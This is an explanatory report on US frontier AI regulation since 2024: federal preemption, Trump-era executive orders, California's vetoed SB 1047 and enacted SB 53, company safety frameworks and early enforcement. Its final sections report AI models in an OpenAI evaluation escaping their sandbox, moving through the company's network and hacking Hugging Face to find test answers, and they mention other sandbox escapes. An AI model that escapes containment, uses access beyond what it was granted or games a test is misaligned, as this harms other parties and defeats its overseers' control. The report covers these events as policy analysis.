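# State AI safety laws, federal resistance to AI regulation, and company safety commitments in the United States since 2024

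## Who can regulate AI in the United States, and how federal policy changed after 2024

Frontier AI regulation in the United States requires the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to look for severe risks and report them. Since 2024 several states, including California and New York, have passed such laws. Congress has not passed one, nor has it passed a law overriding the states. The companies also make their own safety promises, which they can rewrite. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy and named "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three reasons. How strong that reason is depends partly on what the federal government had done by then and partly on what it has the power to do.

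### State power and federal preemption

States can regulate AI companies without permission from Congress because they hold a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which courts call the police power. Congress can override state laws because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above state law. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, divides it into two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute says that it overrides state law, and implied when a court infers from the statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant it to.

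In a hypothetical case, Congress requires AI developers to report a serious safety failure to a federal agency within 15 days, while one state already requires a report within 3 days.

If the federal statute doesn't address state law, both deadlines probably stand, since a company can meet both by reporting on day 3. To avoid the state deadline, a company would have to argue implied preemption. It could argue that Congress chose 15 days so that engineers could find out what went wrong before reporting to the government, and that a 3-day rule defeats this purpose (obstacle preemption). Or it could argue that the federal scheme is so thorough that states cannot regulate the subject at all (field preemption). Field preemption is more drastic because it can remove a strict state rule and leave only a lax federal one, as the Supreme Court did with state rules on grain warehouses in 1947. But field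 preemption has limits. The Court treats nuclear safety as a federal matter, yet it let California restrict new nuclear plants on grounds other than safety.

If Congress does address state law, it could bar states from imposing any reporting duty "in addition to or different from" the federal one. This is ceiling preemption, and it would void the 3-day rule and give every company 15 days. Congress could instead displace only weaker state rules, which would void a neighbouring state's 30-day rule but keep the 3-day rule. This is floor preemption, which Duke University (2022) describes as an express preemption clause joined to an exception for stricter state requirements. The Clean Water Act, for example, displaces state pollution standards looser than the federal one and permits tougher ones, as ChangeLab Solutions explains. A company that calls for "a national standard" could mean either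 kind. Under a floor, it would still have to meet the strictest rule among the states where it does business, whereas under a ceiling it would only have to meet the federal rule.

Most preemption clauses come with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that Congress means to leave alone. In the invented case, Congress could impose a ceiling on reporting deadlines and save ordinary injury lawsuits. The state would lose its 3-day rule, but someone harmed by the failure could still sue. A savings clause does not always protect such lawsuits, however. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a dispute over car safety, the Supreme Court relied partly on a savings clause to hold that Congress had not expressly preempted injury claims, but then held that federal law preempted them by implication. Courts also presume that Congress does not displace the states' police powers unless it makes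 that purpose clear. But the Supreme Court applies this presumption unevenly, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

People who favour broad preemption point to the cost of obeying many sets of rules and to the expertise that federal agencies can gather. Their opponents answer that states can try out different policies, that state officials are closer to voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators overlooked. Both arguments have a long history in other industries, but AI is unusual because Congress has no frontier safety standard of its own to replace state rules. The ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have removed those rules without supplying anything comparable.

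Courts can also strike down a state AI law when no federal statute overrides it. They read the Constitution's grant to Congress of power over interstate commerce as a limit on the states, so a company can challenge a state law whose burden on that commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), includes a related complaint that some of these laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Companies can also object under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. A developer can argue that a law requiring it to publish its risk assessments compels speech. Courts allow states more room when the required disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, but states and developers could fight at length over whether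 an estimate of catastrophic risk meets either condition.

### What binds a company and what does not

A federal statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. It can bind companies directly and preempt state law. A federal agency's regulation can do the same if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.

An executive order is weaker than an act of Congress. The president uses it to direct federal officials, who can use only the powers they already have from the Constitution or Congress. The next president can revoke it. A president can order the Justice Department to sue a state, as Trump did in December 2025, but the state's law stays in force until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or the state changes it.

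An agency's policy statement is weaker still, because it announces how the agency reads the law but cannot settle whether that reading is correct. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

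The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements for frontier AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before releasing them to other trusted partners. A developer that declines the review breaks no law. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways such a scheme can fail: a major developer can decline, the government can define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days can be too short to find the problem. The same report mentions that the administration has also gone beyond voluntary agreements, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

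### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and thresholds

These laws cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and much of their content concerns safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A company can amend a voluntary framework whenever it likes, but a legislature can require the company to publish one and follow it, even if the company still chooses most of the contents.

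Most of these laws define frontier developers by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure and set a second threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the training threshold. At a third of that speed, it would take about five weeks.

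Laws use the number of training operations as a proxy for danger because a company can estimate it before training starts, and so knows in advance whether the law applies. Capability can only be tested later, and people dispute what the tests mean. Computation is also expensive, which keeps the number of covered companies small. But the proxy becomes less accurate over time. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold, and as training methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less computation and stay under it. Biden's order allowed for some of this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and by treating all these figures as temporary until the Commerce Department replaced them.

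Some legislatures add a revenue threshold. California's 2025 law reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The reasoning is that a company of that size can afford compliance staff, but a university laboratory or a start-up may not be able to. As a result, a small company with a dangerous model has lighter legal duties than a large company with a safe one.

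### The federal turn of 2025

Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the closest the federal government had come to mandatory reporting on frontier models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers. Developers would have to describe their training plans, the security around their model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. The order did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

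Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described the order as requiring developers to share safety test results with the government before public release. That was the order's aim, but the Commerce Department had proposed a standing reporting rule in September 2024 and never issued the final version, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* The advocacy group, which wanted the federal safety work to continue, judged the repeal's immediate impact to be limited. Some Republicans in Congress had also objected that the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting such information, a legal objection that does not depend on any view of AI risk.

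In his December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register, Trump described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Evidence of paralysis is hard to find, because the standing rule was still a proposal and there was little compliance burden to measure. The repeal ended a plan for the government to learn about the largest training runs while they were still under way, but its critics could not point to a working inspection regime that Trump had shut down.

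Three days after the repeal, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to identify all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with that policy. It gave them 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI and 180 days to produce an action plan. The order applied only to federal officials, so it placed no duty on AI developers and did not change state law.

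Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest public account of the thinking behind it at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, interpreted the speech as a rebuke to European regulation. The speech changed no rules, but Vance gave a reason to distrust safety rules beyond their cost. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* quotes his argument that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would serve the public or the incumbent.

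There is something to this suspicion. A large company can absorb legal costs that would sink a start-up, and a company that helps to draft a rule can draft it around what it already does. The worry fits some rules much better than others, though. A licence that every developer must obtain would protect the incumbents. A law that begins at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue lands on the incumbents and leaves a start-up alone until it has grown into one. (It could still discourage the start-up's investors, if they expect the duties to be heavy when it gets there.)

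The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body, inside the Commerce Department. On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute's work changed less than its name and the rhetoric around it. It had tested models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept voluntary agreements and testing, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement also gave CAISI the new task of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by foreign governments. Carvao (2025) read the announcement as a commitment to standards,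 with emphasis shifting from safety to secure innovation.

In January, Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned that abolishing the institute would leave a gap in the testing of frontier models. It also guessed, correctly, that the institute might survive under a name that included "innovation". Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon had joined a coalition of more than 45 organisations asking Congress to establish the institute in law, which the group took as a sign of broad support for federal testing. Someone who shared Vance's suspicion could see those companies' support as a reason for caution.

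The action plan, *Winning the Race*, followed on July 23. The administration argues that whichever country leads in AI will gain economically and militarily, and that any delay imposed on American developers helps China, the main rival, which will not accept the same delay. The plan also made the case for growth at home, with more data centres, more energy and fewer permits to wait for. Critics can accept that the race is real and still object that reporting a test result takes little time, and that a government that does not see the results will learn about a dangerous capability from its effects. The plan partly addressed this concern. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it called for the federal government to lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

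The plan was not formally binding, as Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) noted, but it carried a warning to the states. Congress had just left preemption of state AI laws out of its large budget bill. The White House instead proposed that federal AI funding not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025). Under the plan, the federal government should also not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", according to Construction Dive. The plan gave no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one, so state legislators could not tell which laws would put federal funding at risk.

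## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53

In August 2024, while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, California lawmakers passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required frontier AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish. Both bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and target the same few companies, so their differences are a fair guide to which duties the companies objected to.

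### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it and the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the computation thresholds by regulation, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, adjusted for inflation. That minimum would have helped keep smaller companies outside the law as hardware prices fell. If the cost of a 10^26 run dropped to $60 million, for example, new models of that size would no longer be covered.

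SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm or helping someone else cause one.

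Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a prudent developer would have taken. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer that faithfully followed a poor protocol could still have lost. This is the biggest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53, California's current law.

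A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and switching off every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer had to describe in advance when it would do this and consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, but the duty of care extended to copies and modified versions, and opponents complained that the bill favoured closed models over open ones. The complaint had merit, because a company that lets anyone download its model can do little about what people do to it afterwards and so has to take nearly all of its care before release.

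Under SB 1047, developers did not need state approval to release a model, but they had to judge its risks themselves and could not release it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. The attorney general could dispute that judgement in court and ask for an order before any harm occurred. Other duties would have made the judgement easier to check. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and from 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

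For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill covered models trained from scratch only if that computation cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for these models was at least about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

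### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23 that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. The July draft required testing that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, created a Frontier Model Division to write guidance, and let the state sue over an inadequate protocol before anyone had been harmed, which Anthropic called pre-harm enforcement. Anthropic based its objection partly on its own experience with the RSP, which its leaders had spent months drafting and which still proved ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product launch. It argued that an agency that had never trained a frontier model could easily be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and that its mistakes would bind everyone.

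Anthropic instead proposed that companies be required to publish and follow a safety protocol but be free to choose its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly police their honesty. In exchange, a developer would share liability if a substandard protocol contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic defended this by arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, whereas a developer can in principle train a model to refuse.

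Lawmakers adopted about half of Anthropic's proposed changes. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurs. Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Lawmakers kept the customer checks for cloud companies, the whistleblower protection for contractors and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic had wanted to extend the deadline to 15 days, arguing that a shorter one would distract the people dealing with the incident.

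In a second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this". The letter was not an endorsement, though people have sometimes treated it as one. Anthropic still worried that the audit rules could become an indirect form of state control, since a state agency would set the terms for auditors, and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

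On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE", in which it also supported federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that a state law could slow innovation and drive talent away, and that the country needed "a clear federal framework", as reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. The criticism was fair, though a company can consistently object to state regulation whatever it contains. The weakness of OpenAI's position was that it depended on Congress, which still has not acted more than two years later. Anthropic, writing to Newsom that day, agreed that national security risks might in theory be best handled federally but doubted that Congress would act in time.

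The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument in *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), calling the bill's requirements premature and saying they would duplicate federal efforts. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), from Newsom's own party, also opposed the bill. They acknowledged that the August amendments had improved it but still found substantial problems with its basic construction. Two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company for opposing the bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

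In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, so a large model would face strict rules even for trivial uses. He wrote that regulation should be based on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

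The second complaint is weaker than it sounds. Whether a hospital or a greeting-card company deploys a model matters a great deal for errors in medical advice, but very little for whether a stranger can use the same model to help build a weapon. It is irrelevant when a model escapes during testing, before anyone has deployed it. The worry about smaller models is more serious, but it is a reason to extend the bill to more models rather than to veto it.

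When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. After the federal government turned against AI regulation in 2025, it was much harder to argue that the state should let federal work go first.

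### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom then turned to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its later endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic described the group as academics and industry experts and summed up its advice as "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies would decide how to manage catastrophic risk, and the state and the public would have more ways to find out what they had decided. The group's report gave Wiener principles that Newsom himself had commissioned, which made a second veto awkward. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cite the working group and its report, and make the case for transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

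The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, 2025. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York was already considering its own law. The act took effect on January 1, 2026.

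The working group only partly explains Newsom's change of mind. SB 53 keeps the computation threshold he had criticised and adds a revenue threshold for its heavier duties, so it leaves out more small developers than SB 1047 did. The legislature concedes in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation. SB 53 is also harder to adapt, because the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency update the computation thresholds by regulation. If Newsom's objections to the threshold had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. The two bills differ much more in what they require companies to do.

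### The duties in SB 53

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework on their websites describing their approach to ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds that would signal a catastrophic risk, the safeguards applied when a model reaches those thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious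 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be. Similarly, a company must describe its use of third parties but does not have to hire an auditor.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a contact method. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in the system card, the technical document that large companies already tend to publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must explain the redactions as far as they can.

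Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Rules that apply only once a model is released would not cover these risks, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve harm: someone gets at the model weights and death or injury results, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt. The fourth, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert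 the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 partly accommodates companies that want a single federal rule. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets reporting requirements at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with it instead. A developer that chooses this option and violates the federal standard also violates California's law.

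SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can deal with it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

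A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section.

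### Which missing duties changed company positions

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; some expensive fine-tuned models | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | None beyond the company's own framework |
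| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed with a transparency report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year, with a redacted report made public | No requirement, only disclosure of any outside evaluation |
| Incident report | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
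| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers on risk | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers buying enough computation for a covered model | No requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training computation cost, then 30 percent, where there is harm or imminent threat; damages and court orders also available | $1 million per violation |
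| Changing the computation threshold | By agency regulation | By new legislation |

Anthropic gave SB 1047 a hesitant, favourable assessment, but it endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed. SB 53 left out nearly everything Anthropic had objected to in 2024, including the audits under state rules, the new state board, the customer checks, the protection for contractors, and the attorney general's power to seek court orders against unsafe conduct. Its 15-day deadline for incident reports is the one Anthropic had asked for. SB 53 is close to the framework Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it omits a major provision that would have made companies with bad protocols share liability after a catastrophe. It leaves ordinary injury law unchanged.

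That omission is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier reasoning. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic listed transparency as one of three essentials and warned that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 adds penalties for dishonesty and for breaking a framework, but not for having a weak one. Anthropic endorsed it anyway and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, SB 1047. That phrase fits the July draft of SB 1047 better than the final version, whose required protocols Anthropic had called flexible. Anthropic also wrote in its endorsement that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances, which SB 1047 would have made easier.

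OpenAI, by contrast, opposed SB 1047 outright. It argued publicly for federal regulation instead of state regulation, so removing the audit and shutdown requirements would not have met its objection. SB 53's clause on equivalent federal standards comes closer to doing so. By February 2026, OpenAI was answering a complaint under SB 53 by arguing that it had followed its own framework. In doing so it accepted a law already in force, but this does not mean it had supported the bill. Lawmakers also softened SB 53 to overcome industry pushback, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

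The duties that survived in SB 53 were mostly ones the leading companies had already taken on. Lawmakers acknowledge this in the findings, describing published frameworks as an existing industry practice that some developers follow inconsistently. For a company like Anthropic, which already published its policy, the main new burden was legal exposure, and one benefit was that less forthcoming competitors would have to publish too. This doesn't make Anthropic's endorsement insincere, but it does make it weak evidence of how the company would react to a law requiring it to do something new and expensive.

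### How a published framework becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for misleading the public. SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and comply with a safety framework, and makes failure to comply a violation. The attorney general has to prove what the company promised and that it broke that promise, but not that anyone was harmed or that the promise was necessary for safety.

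A developer can still change its framework without the state's permission. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to accept the justification. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can remove it from the framework and then release the model. It cannot lawfully leave the safeguard in the framework and quietly skip it. These rules are useful because outsiders learn that a developer has weakened its commitments while they can still object, and employees who report a breach have legal protection.

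The same mechanism gives a company a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is considering a commitment to four weeks of outside testing before every release. If it puts that in its framework and a deadline cuts the testing to three weeks, it has broken the law. If it promises outside testing "where appropriate", three weeks would seem to more than satisfy the commitment. A careful lawyer will recommend the second wording. The company might do the same amount of testing either way, but with the vaguer promise the public loses a way to tell when the company has done less than it planned.

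Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a separate, voluntary policy. This lets it state ambitions in the RSP without making each one a legal duty, which is reasonable because otherwise it might not state them at all. The drawback is that the RSP, which most people know as Anthropic's safety policy, is not the document it has offered the state for enforcement.

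A company may not be able to cleanly separate its voluntary safety policy from the framework SB 53 requires. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks, so an attorney general could argue that a detailed voluntary policy counts as one whatever its title. Even if that argument failed, the law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic can drop a promise from the RSP, but it could still be liable if it knowingly misled the public about keeping one.

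The idea that SB 53 discourages ambitious promises is inferred from these incentives, and there is little evidence for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED. Fear of liability could have contributed, but so could competition. A company that had already moved its legal duties into a separate document would also have less to fear from keeping a strong voluntary policy.

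### Compliance and enforcement since January 2026

Developers post their frameworks on their own websites but send internal-use summaries and incident reports to the state in confidence. The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release, as Fortune (2026) reported.

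OpenAI denied this, saying the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project argued that, if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

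The dispute shows that a document a company wrote for itself can be hard to enforce. SB 1047 would have required developers to state their compliance requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check them, so ambiguous wording could have been a violation. SB 53 has no such rule, but its good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, so a company that honestly misread its framework would not automatically be excused for breaking it. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant.

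Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing state law, but an investigation was then only a possibility. A week later Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His most visible AI case at that point concerned sexual images generated by xAI's chatbot Grok, an issue that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

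An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting rules much harder. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by KQED, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through the company's research network to a machine with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

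SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report this. KQED concluded that it did not, reasoning that the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. But the law's fourth kind of incident requires no injury and excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking within a sandbox, not an escape from OpenAI's own network. The exclusion fits an earlier case more clearly. In April, as KQED reports, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to get out of its sandbox, so the test was designed to elicit at least the initial breakout.

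It is harder to establish that the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. Exploiting a software flaw defeats a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. Stealing credentials looks more like deception, but the models reportedly used stolen credentials against Hugging Face. The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A lawyer could argue for a duty to report, and OpenAI would have a respectable answer. It seems odd that, under a law about catastrophic AI risk, the duty to report that models escaped their developer's network and attacked another company depends on the meaning of "deceptive".

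SB 1047's definition would have fitted the incident better. It covered a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and critical failures of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that condition too, but it could not have relied on the absence of deception, and the reporting deadline would have been 72 hours.

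It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is not due until January 2027. OpenAI might also have had to mention the danger in its periodic summaries of internal risk, but those are confidential. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

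Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said that it looked forward to providing information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

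Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleged that the company had missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled, and that the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, leaving the full extent of the problem unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

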